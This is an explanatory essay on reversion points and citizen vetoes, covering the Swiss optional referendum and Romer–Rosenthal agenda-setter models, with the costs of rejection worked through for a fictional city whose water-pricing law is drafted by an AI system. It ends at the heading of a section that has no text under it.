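# Reversion points and the cost of rejecting a policy proposal

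## What a citizen veto is and what can follow a No

A reversion point is the policy that applies if voters reject a proposal. Voters are choosing between the proposal and the reversion point, so both shape the result. Depending on the reversion point, a No may mean that the public loses a useful policy for good, waits a year for a better version, or ends up with something worse than the law it had before. The issue arises wherever one party writes policy and everyone else can only accept or reject it, as would happen if an AI system drafted laws for citizens to vote on.

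A fictional city uses 20 million cubic metres of water a year and charges 2 francs per cubic metre, which brings in 40 million francs. The council asks an AI system to draft a new water-pricing law. The draft raises the charge to 3 francs and spends the extra money on replacing leaking pipes. Citizens vote on it, and a majority says No.

The old law may simply stay in force. Water costs 2 francs, as before, and the pipes go on leaking.

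The old law may also expire after a No. Suppose the existing water tariff expires on 31 December unless voters approve a successor. If they vote No, the utility will have no legal right to bill anybody after that date, so water will be free and the utility will have no money to pump it.

In an ordinary year, a rule that continues last year's budget has the same effect as keeping the old law, but in a dry year the two differ. Suppose the city bans garden hoses and water sales fall to 16 million cubic metres. Under the old law, the price stays at 2 francs per cubic metre, so the utility collects only 32 million francs. Under the budget rule, the utility may spend 40 million francs again and has to charge 2.50 francs per cubic metre to raise it.

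The AI system may also write a changed version, called a redraft, which the city votes on in the spring. A redraft doesn't settle which policy applies between the two votes, when people still need water. If the old tariff stays in force, the wait is an inconvenience, but if there is no tariff at all, the city has a few months to agree before it runs out of money.

### Proposers, reversion rules and the median voter

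The proposer is whoever writes the proposal that goes to the vote, in this case the AI system. A citizen veto is the power of voters to reject a proposal without writing one themselves. The reversion rule is the legal rule that sets the reversion point and what may happen next, such as whether a redraft may go to another vote. Under an old-law rule, the existing law stays in force after a No. Under an expiry rule, the existing law or budget ends unless voters approve a new one. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, assume that the law generally sets the reversion rule and that the proposer cannot change it. This assumption matters because a proposer who could also choose the reversion point would have much more power.

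The last term is the median voter, whose preferred policy has half of the other voters on either side. Suppose five voters would ideally set the water charge at 1, 1.80, 2.20, 3 and 4 francs, and each votes for whichever option is closer to that ideal. The median voter is the one at 2.20. If a No keeps an old law that charges 2 francs, a proposal to charge 3 francs fails by three votes to two, because the median voter and the two who want a lower charge vote No. If the old tariff has expired, so that a No means a charge of zero, the same proposal passes by four to one, because the median voter and the voter at 1.80 now vote Yes. Only the result of a No differs between the two cases. In this simple model a majority always votes as the median voter does, which is why much of the theory focuses on that voter.

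Romer and Rosenthal use "status quo" and "fall-back position" interchangeably, as do many later writers. This is harmless under an old-law rule but misleading under an expiry rule, because "status quo" ordinarily means things as they are now. Under an expiry rule, a voter who says No to keep things as they are will instead leave the waterworks without funding.

Expiry is only the simplest case. In Oregon, as Romer and Rosenthal describe the system of the time, a school board needed the voters' approval for any budget above a statutory amount, and the district fell back on that amount after a No. Simplifying slightly, the amount was a base related to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. By 1978 that works out to about 37 times the base, and it had no connection with the district's current spending. In Switzerland, according to a fact sheet from the Swiss Parliament,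 the vote on some bills takes place only after the law has entered into force. The law on the ballot is then the status quo on voting day, and a No removes it.

### The Swiss optional referendum

Switzerland has had a citizen veto over ordinary national laws since 1874. The Swiss call it the optional referendum because a vote takes place only if somebody demands one.

A recent Swiss law on electronic identity (the e-ID Act) shows the sequence. Both chambers of parliament passed it on 20 December 2024, the larger one by 170 votes to 25. The Swiss government's *Parliament adopts the e-ID Act* (2024) gave 9 January 2025 as the planned date of publication in the Federal Gazette and 21 April as the expected end of the period for objections. Under Article 141 of the Federal Constitution (Swiss Confederation, 2024), 50,000 eligible voters or eight cantons (the member states of the federation) have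 100 days from publication to demand a national vote, which must then be held. The article applies mainly to federal acts, but it also covers some treaties and federal decrees, and emergency acts that last more than a year.

Almost any adult citizen can start the process. ch.ch's *How is a referendum launched?*, a guide for voters, says they can do so from abroad and without forming a committee, and that several groups from different political camps may collect signatures against the same law. The last provision matters because people often oppose the same law for opposite reasons. When Swiss voters rejected a pension reform in 2017, the right had attacked it for raising monthly benefits by 70 francs, and the far left for raising women's retirement age from 64 to 65.

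If the vote takes place, a simple majority of those voting decides. Only constitutional amendments also need a majority of the cantons. On 27 September 2020 an amendment of the Hunting Act won in 15 cantons and lost in 11, by the Federal Statistical Office's count, but failed because only 48.1 per cent of voters had said Yes. There is no minimum turnout, so staying at home cannot invalidate a Swiss vote. Italy requires half the electorate to take part when citizens vote on repealing a law, and in June 2025 its government asked people to stay at home. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) records that all five questions failed for lack of turnout, although majorities of those voting supported them.

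Legally, a No means that the act does not enter into force and the existing law continues. Switzerland therefore uses an old-law rule for ordinary acts. Under Article 15 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, only has to confirm the result after any appeals are settled and publish it. Voters cannot strike out a single article or record which part they objected to. To propose their own text, they need a popular initiative, which requires 100,000 signatures in 18 months and proposes changes to the Constitution.

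Lawyers call this referendum "suspensive" because the new law cannot take effect before the vote. The term does not mean that a No only postpones the law. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, argued in 2005 that this delay helps opponents, since voters are more willing to oppose a law not yet in force than one they have seen at work. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* reproduces the passage. If the commission is right, two votes on the same text could come out differently depending on whether the new law is already in force.

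In *Threat of referendum 'sword' keeps politicians in check*, the journalist Lukas Leuzinger counted 2,459 Swiss legislative changes that were open to an optional referendum up to about 2018. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on 177 of them, and voters vetoed 78, which is about 3 per cent of all the changes and 44 per cent of those that reached a vote. A later count in the Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) lists 209 optional referendums, in which voters accepted 58 per cent of the laws.

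A rejection can have different consequences. The No to the pension reform wiped out seven years of parliamentary work, as Leuzinger puts it. In 2021 voters also rejected an electronic identity law, partly over worries about the role it gave to private companies. Parliament wrote a new version in which the state runs most of the system, and Labud and colleagues report that about 50.4 per cent of voters approved it in September 2025. That No led to a different law about four years later. The formal rule was the same both times, but the cases differed in whether and how soon somebody could come up with a redraft that a majority would accept.

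The fictional city's tariff would not fall under this procedure. Article 76 of the Constitution leaves water management to the cantons, which may charge for water use within limits set by federal legislation. But a federal act that changed those limits would be open to an optional referendum, whether civil servants or an AI system drafted it.

### Citizens as authors and as editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that the people of a democracy should have two roles in lawmaking, as authors and as editors. As authors, they act together, mostly through elections, to search for policies supported by "public reasons", considerations that everyone in the community accepts as relevant. This guards against overlooking a good policy. As editors, they act as individuals and groups to challenge laws that serve some special interest, which guards against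 letting a bad policy through. Pettit finds the same division in the seventeenth-century writer James Harrington, who wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. The water-pricing vote is close to Harrington's scheme, with an AI system in place of the senate.

Pettit's model is a newspaper editor, and he distinguishes three kinds of control that the editor has over writers. The editor can reject an article, amend it or negotiate over it (interventional control). Writers who expect objections tone their articles down in advance (inhibitory control). The editor also shares responsibility for articles published unchanged, because the editor could have stepped in (virtual control).

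The Swiss case includes all three kinds of control. The 78 rejected laws are examples of interventional control. Inhibitory control is harder to count, but Leuzinger writes that the prospect of a referendum often leads the parliamentary majority to seek a compromise with likely opponents. During the debates on the energy law that voters approved in 2017, the left and centre partly met business demands, for example with extra money for energy-efficient renovation. Virtual control covers, in principle, the more than 2,200 laws that nobody successfully challenged. But that count presumably mixes laws that people were content with and laws that went through because no one had the time or money to collect 50,000 signatures.

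Pettit's scheme also fits a citizen veto less well than his editing metaphor suggests. His editors are individuals and minorities, and he wants an impartial body such as a court or an ombudsman to judge their complaints. A referendum gives that judgement to the majority, and he considers majority tyranny one of the two ways bad laws get through. He treats voting on policy by plebiscite as part of the author's role. The Swiss signature stage, where a small minority can force reconsideration of a law, is close to what he means by editing, but the vote that follows only partly fits. Still, citizens who can say No to a text but cannot change it are in the position of an editor rather than an author.

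Citizens with a veto also have less power than a newspaper editor, who can ask for changes to a rejected article and usually has something else to print. Citizens can only reject a proposal, and the reversion rule then decides which policy applies. Pettit (2004) gives a test that shows this weakness in a note in *Depoliticizing Democracy*. He writes that people can control a government without actively intervening, so far as the government would act differently if their views were different.

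Under the expiry rule, the median of the five voters, whose ideal charge is 2.20 francs, approves a charge of 3. If her ideal fell to 1.60, well below what she pays today, she would still approve it, because 3 francs is nearer to her ideal than a waterworks with no income. The policy would stay the same despite the large change in her views. Under the old-law rule the draft fails in both cases, and a proposer who wants it to pass has to lower the charge towards her ideal. She has the same vote under either rule, but only the old-law rule gives the proposer much reason to care what she thinks. Romer and Rosenthal based their model of the proposer's power on the threat of the fall-back, a threat that grows as the fall-back gets worse.

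That seems to favour old-law rules, but they can also delay changes that are needed. If the pipes do need replacing, every No leaves them leaking, and an electorate that can always keep the old law may do so for years. Critics of divided power make a more general complaint that too many veto points lead to gridlock. Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* argues that this objection fails. For a citizen veto, the strength of the objection depends largely on the reversion rule. It is serious if a No puts an end to a good policy, but much weaker if a better draft comes back in the spring.

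The question, then, is whether a reversion rule can make a veto delay a policy rather than end it, and how much control citizens would lose as a result. Suppose the city lets the AI system resubmit its 3-franc tariff every spring, with small changes, until it passes. The pipes get replaced sooner or later, and a No does the city little harm. But if voters can decide only the year in which they start paying 3 francs, they may no longer have a veto.

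## Working out what a rejection costs

A rejection costs what the proposal would have brought, minus what people get instead. For the fictional city, the first step is to estimate how much better off it would be each year under the 3-franc tariff than under the old law, after paying for the pipes. Suppose the gain is 100 units a year, which is a million francs if each unit is 10,000 francs.

For a real policy, this yearly gain is often the hardest number to find. Economists sometimes infer it from house prices, which rise if buyers think a newly approved measure is worth more than the taxes that pay for it. *The Value of School Facilities* (Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein, 2008) found that home prices in Californian school districts rose as soon as a referendum on school buildings passed, which implied that buyers valued each dollar of spending at $1.50 or more. On that estimate, a district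 that votes down $10 million of building work gives up a net gain of at least $5 million. Lang studied votes on land conservation and found that prices rose by about 0.68 to 1.12 per cent for every $1,000 per household that voters authorised, or roughly $2,000 to $3,400 on a $300,000 house. Both results are averages for one kind of spending, so the city could not use either to value its pipes.

### Permanent loss and delay

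A gain next year is worth less than the same gain today, partly because people expect to be richer later and will need it less. The discount rate measures how much less. At 4 per cent, a gain of 100 is worth 100/1.04, or about 96, if it arrives in a year, and 100/1.04², or about 92, if it arrives in two. If a policy would bring a gain of 100 every year from next year onwards, rejecting it for good costs the sum of these values, which is 100/0.04, or 2,500.

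If the same proposal passes two years later, the city loses only the first two of those yearly gains. They add up to about 189, or 7.5 per cent of the permanent loss.

Governments disagree about the right rate and sometimes change it. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3 per cent for gains up to 30 years away and lower rates after that. The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in November 2026. At 3 per cent, the permanent loss rises from 2,500 to 3,333, but the loss from a two-year delay rises only from 189 to 191. The choice of rate therefore matters a lot if a rejection might be final, but hardly at all if the policy will soon return.

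### Redrafts, dilution and expiry

A redraft may also fail. Suppose the city votes on one every two years, and each has a 60 per cent chance of passing. The wait then has a 60 per cent chance of lasting two years and costing 189, a 24 per cent chance of lasting four years and costing 363, and so on. The expected cost is about 299.

A redraft may also suffer dilution, meaning that it is worth less than the original because its author had to give something up to win votes. If the redraft passes after two years but yields 90 a year instead of 100, the city loses 189 from the delay and then 10 a year for ever. At a 4 per cent discount rate, that second loss is worth 250 at the time of the second vote and 231 today, so the total is about 420. Dilution costs more than the delay here because it is permanent. At the same rate, any dilution above about 8 per cent costs more than a two-year delay.

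The calculations so far assume that the old tariff stays in force during the wait. Under an expiry rule, it lapses. If having no tariff is 300 a year worse for the city than the old law, the city is 400 a year worse off than if the proposal had passed, and two years of this cost about 754. If no successor ever passed, the cost would be 10,000, although a city with no income from water would presumably find some way to restore it.

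Each further vote also costs money. If a vote costs 5, the repeated votes in the 0.6 case add about 7 to the 299.

One formula covers all of this. Let *G* be the yearly gain over the old law, *L* the yearly loss from expiry (zero under an old-law rule), *r* the discount rate and *T* the number of years between votes. Let *p* be the chance that each redraft passes, *D* the yearly dilution and *K* the cost of each further vote. Finally, let *b* = 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, which is what a franc at the next vote is worth today. The expected cost *C* is then

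$$C = (G+L)\,\frac{1-b}{r} + b\left(K + p\,\frac{D}{r} + (1-p)\,C\right)$$

The first term is the loss up to the next vote. At that vote the city pays *K*. With probability *p* the redraft passes, and the city loses *D* a year from then on. Otherwise it is back where it started and faces *C* again. Solving for *C* gives

$$C = \frac{(G+L)(1-b)/r + b\,(K + pD/r)}{1-(1-p)\,b}$$

With every complication included (expiry, dilution, a 0.6 chance and a vote cost of 5), a rejection costs about 1,425. The table gives the simpler cases at two discount rates, without the cost of votes.

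| What follows the No | Cost at 4% | Cost at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The policy never returns | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| It passes unchanged after two years | 189 | 191 |
| Redrafts of equal value go to a vote every two years, each with a 0.6 chance | 299 | 307 |
| A redraft worth 90 a year passes after two years | 420 | 506 |
| It passes unchanged after two years, and expiry costs 300 a year meanwhile | 754 | 765 |

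The 0.6 may be inaccurate because it combines the chance that anybody brings the proposal back with the chance that voters then accept it. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied both in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, using 1,640 votes on land conservation that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. They compared places where a measure narrowly failed with places where one narrowly passed. The two groups had similar incomes and education levels, so the result of the vote probably caused later differences between them. Over the next five years, places where a measure had narrowly failed held about 0.47 more votes and passed about 0.28 more measures on average. Gill and colleagues interpret this as nearly half of municipalities trying again and just over a quarter succeeding.

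Dividing 0.28 by 0.47 gives 0.6, so the assumed chance is about right for measures that come back. But on this reading, more than half don't come back within five years. If 28 per cent of rejected policies pass after five years and the rest never do, a rejection costs about 1,925 on average, or 77 per cent of a permanent loss. If the rest instead have the same chance of passing in every later five-year period, the figure falls to about 1,090. Both are far above 299. These are rough estimates, since the study counts votes rather than municipalities and its records don't show whether a later measure concerned the same land.

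The study also has some evidence on dilution. Between one vote and the next, municipalities whose measure had failed cut the amount they asked for per head by about 40 per cent relative to those whose measure had passed. This probably overstates dilution, because municipalities that had won tended to ask for more the next time, which widens the gap. The gap is also smaller among close results. Still, Gill and colleagues conclude that places where a first measure fails never catch up, on average, in conservation funding.

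### When a delay is as bad as a loss

The loss from a two-year delay is only 7.5 per cent of the permanent loss because the gain, once it starts, goes on for ever. If another law will replace the tariff in ten years anyway, the permanent loss is only 811, and the loss from the same delay is 23 per cent of that. A hose ban for this summer's drought is worth nothing next spring, so a delay until then is a complete loss. A delay is also a complete loss if a national fund's offer to pay for the pipes closes before the second vote.

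Rejecting a land conservation proposal can do irreversible damage. Gill and colleagues give the example of a farm that a municipality wants to protect. The owner sets the price, and the municipality either pays it or doesn't get the farm. Officials can't respond to a rejection by proposing a cheaper version, and if the owner sells to a developer in the meantime, they can't propose the purchase again at all. But the wider policy may survive. Park Ridge, a borough in New Jersey, held conservation votes in 2003, 2009, 2010 and 2012. The cost of a rejection therefore depends on whether the policy is taken to be the purchase of one farm, which may be lost permanently, or the whole conservation programme, which may only be delayed.

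When a policy's benefits build up slowly, the loss during a delay is smaller than the total loss the delay causes. Frank, Gantois and Missirian (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Local Conservation Ballots*, used birdwatchers' records to compare places on either side of the vote threshold, and found that approved measures had modest effects on the number of birds, which built up over ten years. Suppose a policy's yearly gain builds up in the same way, from 10 in the first year to 100 in the tenth, and then stays there. A two-year delay loses 30 during the delay itself, but each later increase also arrives two years late, so the total loss before discounting is 200.

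A pandemic plan has to be ready before the next pandemic, and nobody knows when that will be. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the plan will save 5,000, its average gain is 100 a year, and the formula gives the usual cost for a two-year delay. But the actual cost of the delay will be zero 96 times out of 100 and about 5,000 the other four. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5 per cent for such policies, because their benefits come when society is at its poorest. At that rate, losing the plan permanently costs 6,667.

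### When a rejection is a gain

If the proposal would have made the city worse off by 100 a year, *G* is negative and the same calculation gives the amount a No saves. A No saves 2,500 if it is final, but only 189 if the proposal comes back unchanged and passes two years later. This creates a problem for anyone designing a reversion rule. If proposals can return quickly, little is lost by rejecting a good one by mistake, but little is gained by rejecting a bad one either, unless something in the process sorts the good from the bad.

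Rejecting a proposal can be worthwhile if it leads to a better redraft. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a redraft makes up for a two-year delay if it is worth a little over 8 per cent more each year than the original. The second version of the Swiss electronic identity law came after a four-year wait, so it would have to be worth about 17 per cent more each year than the first to make up for the delay.

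Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody changes the text, because voters may learn more in the meantime. Suppose the city wants to dam a valley. The dam is equally likely to be worth 300 a year or minus 100, and voters will learn which within two years from studies now under way. The average gain is 100 a year, so approving the dam today is worth 2,500. If voters reject it now and return to it in two years, they can approve it only if the studies are favourable. That gives them a 50% chance of gaining 7,500 in two years, which is worth 3,467 today. Rejecting the dam now is therefore worth 967 more than approving it, even though the dam's average value is positive.

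Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wilderness as their example. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "quasi-option value" to mean the value of what people learn by postponing an irreversible commitment. For the dam, that value is 1,156, the difference between waiting with the studies (3,467) and without them (2,311). Subtracting the 189 that the delay costs leaves the 967.

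Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment uses "option value" for the net figure, the advantage of being able to wait over having to decide now or never. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas, which are easy to confuse, are related. Someone who has already counted the cost of delay should add the 1,156, because adding the 967 would count the delay twice.

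Uncertainty alone is a good reason to reject a proposal only if approval is hard to undo. Suppose the uncertain proposal is a tariff, which the city can repeal at no cost. The city can adopt the tariff now, collect two years of gains on average, and repeal it if the news is bad. This is worth 3,656, which is 189 more than waiting. The difference is exactly the cost of a delay.

Rejecting a proposal is sometimes the irreversible choice. A municipality that buys a farm can sell it later, but if it votes No and the farm becomes a housing estate, it can't turn the estate back into a farm. The value of waiting for information is then a reason to vote Yes. Freeman and Groom advise officials to analyse irreversible outcomes such as extinction with methods that value keeping options open, because ordinary discounting works badly for such outcomes.

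A group of voters may also make worse use of the option to wait than a single investor would. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner, 2012) models voters who receive information over time and can postpone a project to a second period. In that model, society may be better off if postponement is impossible. A voter who waits may be in the minority when the later decision is made, a risk that a single investor does not face.

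### Whose gains and losses the sum leaves out

The total gain of 100 a year may include large losses for some people. Suppose households on average incomes gain 150 from the new tariff and households on half that income lose 50. Freeman and Groom recommend weights that would count the poorer households' losses about 2.4 times as much, which reduces the total gain to 30. If the losers had a third of the average income, their weight would be about 3.9 and the weighted total would be negative, so rejecting the tariff would count as a gain. Freeman and Groom add that the British government uses such weights inconsistently.

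Discounting gives little weight to people who live much later. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a gain of 100 in fifty years counts as 14 today. For policies that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom want officials to publish the undiscounted gains and losses over time as well, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

The estimate of *G* may also leave out other people. House prices reflect what buyers will pay and reveal little about tenants. A village downstream that shares the city's river has no vote on the tariff, and the city's accountants may not count the village's water either.

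The formula also leaves out the value of having the final say. Some citizens might prefer a slightly worse law they accepted to a better one they had refused, and for them a figure of 189 or 2,500 overstates the cost of rejection. The formula also treats the proposal as fixed, although a proposer who expects a rejection may write a different one.

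## Predicting how the reversion rule changes the proposal

Proposers who know what will happen if voters reject a proposal can work out what voters will accept and write the proposal accordingly. In Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, one proposer, such as a school superintendent, puts a budget to a single vote. If voters reject it, the school district gets the budget prescribed by law. The proposer wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what each voter wants. Everyone votes for whichever of the two budgets they prefer.

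A superintendent who sincerely believes that schools are good for the town will want to spend more on them than most voters do, just as a selfish one would.

### How much a proposer can get

Let *m* be the median voter's ideal budget and *q* the reversion point, and suppose that *q* is the lower of the two. Suppose also that she minds spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. A No leaves the budget *m* − *q* below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to *m* − *q* above it. Since a majority votes as she does, the largest proposal that passes is

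$$m + (m - q) = 2m - q$$

At exactly 2*m* − *q* she is indifferent, and the model assumes that indifferent voters say Yes.

Suppose the voter's ideal budget is 100. If rejecting the proposal means no budget, the largest budget that can pass is 200. If the reversion point is 60, the largest is 140. If the reversion point is 100 or more, no budget above it can pass, and the proposer keeps the reversion budget because it doesn't want a lower one.

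In the fictional city, the median voter's ideal water charge is 2.20 francs. If a No vote keeps the old charge of 2 francs, an AI system that wanted the highest possible charge could get 2.40. If the old tariff has expired, it could get 4.40, which is more than any of the five voters wants.

Voters never reject a budget in this model, because the proposer never asks for more than will pass. But the reversion point still matters a great deal to the median voter. With a budget of 200 she is 100 away from her ideal, as badly off as with no budget, whereas with 140 she is only 40 away. Counting rejections would not reveal this difference between the two rules, because there are none under either.

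A harsher reversion point also helps a given draft pass, as it helped the 3-franc tariff. Romer and Rosenthal prove that lowering the reversion point never reduces the votes for a proposal to spend more, as long as each voter has one ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it.

If two candidates competed for votes instead, each would move towards the median voter until both offered 100, whatever the reversion point was. So if the reversion point affects actual budgets, that is a sign that somebody controls what goes to the vote. This is why the two authors proposed testing their model on Oregon's school districts.

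Voters may be better off with less to vote on. Suppose a school board can spend 80 without a vote and needs approval only to go higher. It can then get at most 120. If it needs approval for every franc, it can get 200, because rejecting the proposal would leave the schools with no money.

The formula 2*m* − *q* assumes that the median voter minds overspending and underspending equally. If she would suffer more from a closed school than from an equal amount of overspending, a budget above 200 would pass. The median voter may also not be the one whose consent decides the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to demolish a bridge and build a new one, with three voters who would each like to spend a different amount. As the old bridge gets better, the largest budget that can pass falls, but the deciding voter keeps changing. At times it is one of the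 two with more extreme preferences.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, once a new bridge is worth building, the condition of the old one doesn't affect how big the new one should be. But a department that controls the proposal has good reason to consider the old bridge's condition, because if it is bad enough, the voters will approve a new bridge that all three of them think is too expensive.

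### The case against expiry rules

When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, the US Congress was considering a bill that would have required it to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years and to review each from a base of zero. Supporters of this "sunset legislation" wanted to end programmes that had outlived their use. Most critics complained about the workload, or about leaving the armed forces and the courts without funds during a review.

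The two authors also objected that such a law could make agencies more powerful. Congress won't let the defence budget fall to zero, so an agency that writes its own budget proposal can ask for more when zero is the alternative. They thought this most likely when committees were overloaded with reviews, or distracted by a crisis such as Watergate, and approved budgets with little scrutiny. They concluded that a reversion point above zero is a better way to limit spending as long as agencies control the proposals, but acknowledged that this went beyond their formal model.

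Their argument concerns programmes that people want to keep, and the formula also shows when the argument stops working. Suppose a programme costs 150 a year under the old law, but the median voter now wants to spend only 50 on it. Under an old-law rule, the proposer leaves the law alone and the programme still costs 150. Under an expiry rule, the programme can get at most 100, and if the median voter wants to spend nothing, it ends.

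In general, if the proposer always wants more, the median voter is better off with expiry only when the old law spends more than twice her ideal amount. In the fictional city, that means an old water charge above 4.40 francs. Expiry therefore suits programmes that have lost most of their support, but it is dangerous for essentials such as a water supply.

### Proposers with moderate aims

A proposer may want to spend only up to a certain amount. If its own ideal is 120, it proposes 120 whether the reversion point is 0 or 80, because 120 would pass in either case. The reversion point limits the proposer only when it is above 80. At 90, for example, the most the proposer can get is 110.

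Romer and Rosenthal call this a trivial change to the model, but they have in mind a proposer from the group that wants to spend the most. The change matters more when the proposer is close to the median voter. If the median voter's ideal is 100 and the proposer's is 105, the proposer will never propose more than 105, however harsh the reversion point. An expiry rule would then do little harm through the proposals that pass, although an accidental No could still be a disaster.

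It is hard to know the proposer's aims in advance. A reversion point of 90 keeps the budget at or below 110 even if everyone has misjudged those aims. Elections don't solve this problem. An elected school board might limit its proposal for fear of losing office, but the people willing to spend time and money on getting elected may be the ones who care most about schools.

### Uncertain turnout

The proposer may also misjudge the vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their model to uncertain turnout in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*. In this version, as described in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982), each citizen votes with a fixed probability that the proposer knows. The proposer tries to get the largest budget on average, so it may be worth risking a defeat.

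A simpler example shows why the reversion point affects that risk. Suppose the median among those who turn out is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. If the reversion point is 60, a proposal of 120 passes when the median is at least 90, which happens three times out of four. The budget is then 105 on average, which is more than the 100 the proposer could be sure of getting.

| Reversion point | Best proposal for the proposer | Chance that it passes | Average budget |
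|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 100% | 160 |
| 40 | 120 | 100% | 120 |
| 60 | 120 | 75% | 105 |
| 80 | 120 | 50% | 100 |

If rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, it has too much to lose and asks only for an amount that will pass even with the worst possible turnout, but it still gets 160. If rejection leaves it with 80, it has less to lose and takes more risk, and voters reject half of its proposals. The rule with the fewest rejections therefore also produces the most overspending, so a long run of Yes votes is poor evidence that voters like what they are getting.

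Moving the reversion point between 40 and 80 changes the proposal's chance of passing but not the proposal itself. This pattern depends on the distribution of voters. Ladha and colleagues note that when turnout is uncertain, a higher reversion point could in theory raise or lower proposals.

### Voters who don't know what is in the proposal

The median voter can hold the proposer to 2*m* − *q* only if she knows what she is voting on. In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) assumes that voters know the old policy but are unsure what the new one contains and what the proposer wants. A moderate proposal then wins no extra votes, because voters cannot see that it is moderate. The proposer therefore loses nothing by putting its own favourite policy on the ballot, and voters have to guess whether they prefer it to the old one.

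Voters in Lupia's model do better when they have cues. A source they trust may tell them whether the proposal lies to the left or right of the old policy. They may also infer that the change is not trivial if the proposer paid for an expensive campaign, since nobody would do so for a trivial one. The proposer has a reason to moderate its proposal only if doing so changes the cues voters get.

### Rival proposals

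All these results depend on one party having a monopoly on proposals. If a group that wanted to spend less could answer a proposal of 200 with one of 190, most voters would prefer 190. Somebody else could then offer 180, and so on down to 100.

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would get that far in practice. Drafting an alternative and campaigning for it cost money, and people who want slightly lower taxes may not think it worth the effort. A proposer who knows this can propose somewhat more than 100 without provoking a rival.

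Unlimited competition may also fail to produce a decision. In the bridge example, if the old bridge is in fairly good condition, two voters may prefer it to the best compromise for a new one, while a different pair prefers another new bridge to the old one. Every option then loses to some other option. A single proposer does produce a decision, though one that suits the proposer.

### When an accepted policy becomes the next reversion point

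Under an old-law rule, the policy voters accept this year becomes next year's reversion point. This can lead them to refuse a policy they like.

Suppose the city has a drought. For this year only, the median voter would prefer a charge of 3 francs, because it would stop people wasting water. The higher charge is worth 10 to her this year, but keeping it would leave her worse off by 4 in every ordinary year afterwards. The AI system prefers 3 francs in all years, and only it can make proposals. If she votes Yes, 3 francs becomes the law and the system will never propose going back. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the later losses are equivalent to losing 100 today, so she votes No, although both of them prefer the higher charge this year.

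Dziuda and Loeper (2011) analyse this problem in a draft of *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. Two players repeatedly choose between the same two policies while their preferences change, and neither can switch policies without the other's consent. In one numerical example, both players prefer the same policy on average, one clearly and the other only slightly. They would vote differently in 34 per cent of periods if each voted for what suited them at the time, but they actually do so in 77 per cent.

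The reversion point matters only when the two players disagree, and whenever they disagree, the player less enthusiastic about the first policy wants the second. She therefore defends the second policy even when she would currently prefer the first. The other player does the same for the first policy. Both then expect more disagreement in future, which makes it even more important to each of them to have the policy they want when they disagree already in place.

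Dziuda and Loeper (2016) find that two players with almost identical preferences can fail to ever agree if they care enough about the future. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), they add that the effect grows when an institution requires more consensus and when circumstances change more quickly.

They also find that the problem disappears under simple majority rule, because one pivotal voter can then change the policy back whenever she likes. A citizen veto doesn't give the median voter this power, even though a referendum looks like simple majority rule. She can block a change, but she can't get a vote on returning to 2 francs unless the proposer agrees, so the two-player model fits her situation better. If citizens could propose a repeal themselves, she could accept the higher charge in the drought and vote it out afterwards.

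An expiry date would also solve her problem, as long as the old charge of 2 francs came back when the drought tariff ended. She would gain 10 this year and lose nothing later. Dziuda and Loeper support such sunset provisions when circumstances change only temporarily. Their advice seems to contradict Romer and Rosenthal only because the two models describe different arrangements. In the 1978 paper, one side writes every proposal and expiry leaves nothing in place. Dziuda and Loeper's later model gives neither side special power to propose, and the choice is always between the same two policies. A designer therefore needs to know whether the expiry of a new law brings back the old law or leaves a gap.

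### Permanent and temporary spending

Lasting reversion points can also be useful when power changes hands. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget every year between a public good and private payments. It compares public-good spending that lapses each year with spending that continues until somebody changes it. Continuing programmes lead to more spending on the public good and, under some conditions, make both parties better off in expectation. The party out of power doesn't have to fear that its rival will set public-good spending starting from zero.

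That result assumes a stable economy. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the value of the public good changes over time, each party can block the other, and the proposer is chosen at random. If all spending lapses without an agreement, the amount spent depends on who is in power. If all of it continues, the parties may get stuck at last year's level, or may agree to something against their present interests because they worry about next year's negotiation.

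In their two-period model, a mixture of the two works best, with the parties agreeing on a permanent amount and then adding or subtracting a temporary one. The city could set a permanent charge of 2 francs and add a franc for this summer only. The median voter could vote for the extra franc without committing herself to anything later.

Over longer periods, the parties need either well-chosen expiry dates or a rule that adjusts to circumstances. Bowen and colleagues mention that tax rates in ancient Egypt depended on how far the Nile flooded, and that recessions trigger longer unemployment benefits in the United States. A water charge that rose when the reservoir was low and fell when it filled would work the same way. The rule would also have to cover the right circumstances, and lawmakers can plan for a drought more easily than for an event they don't expect.

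### Several rounds before a deadline

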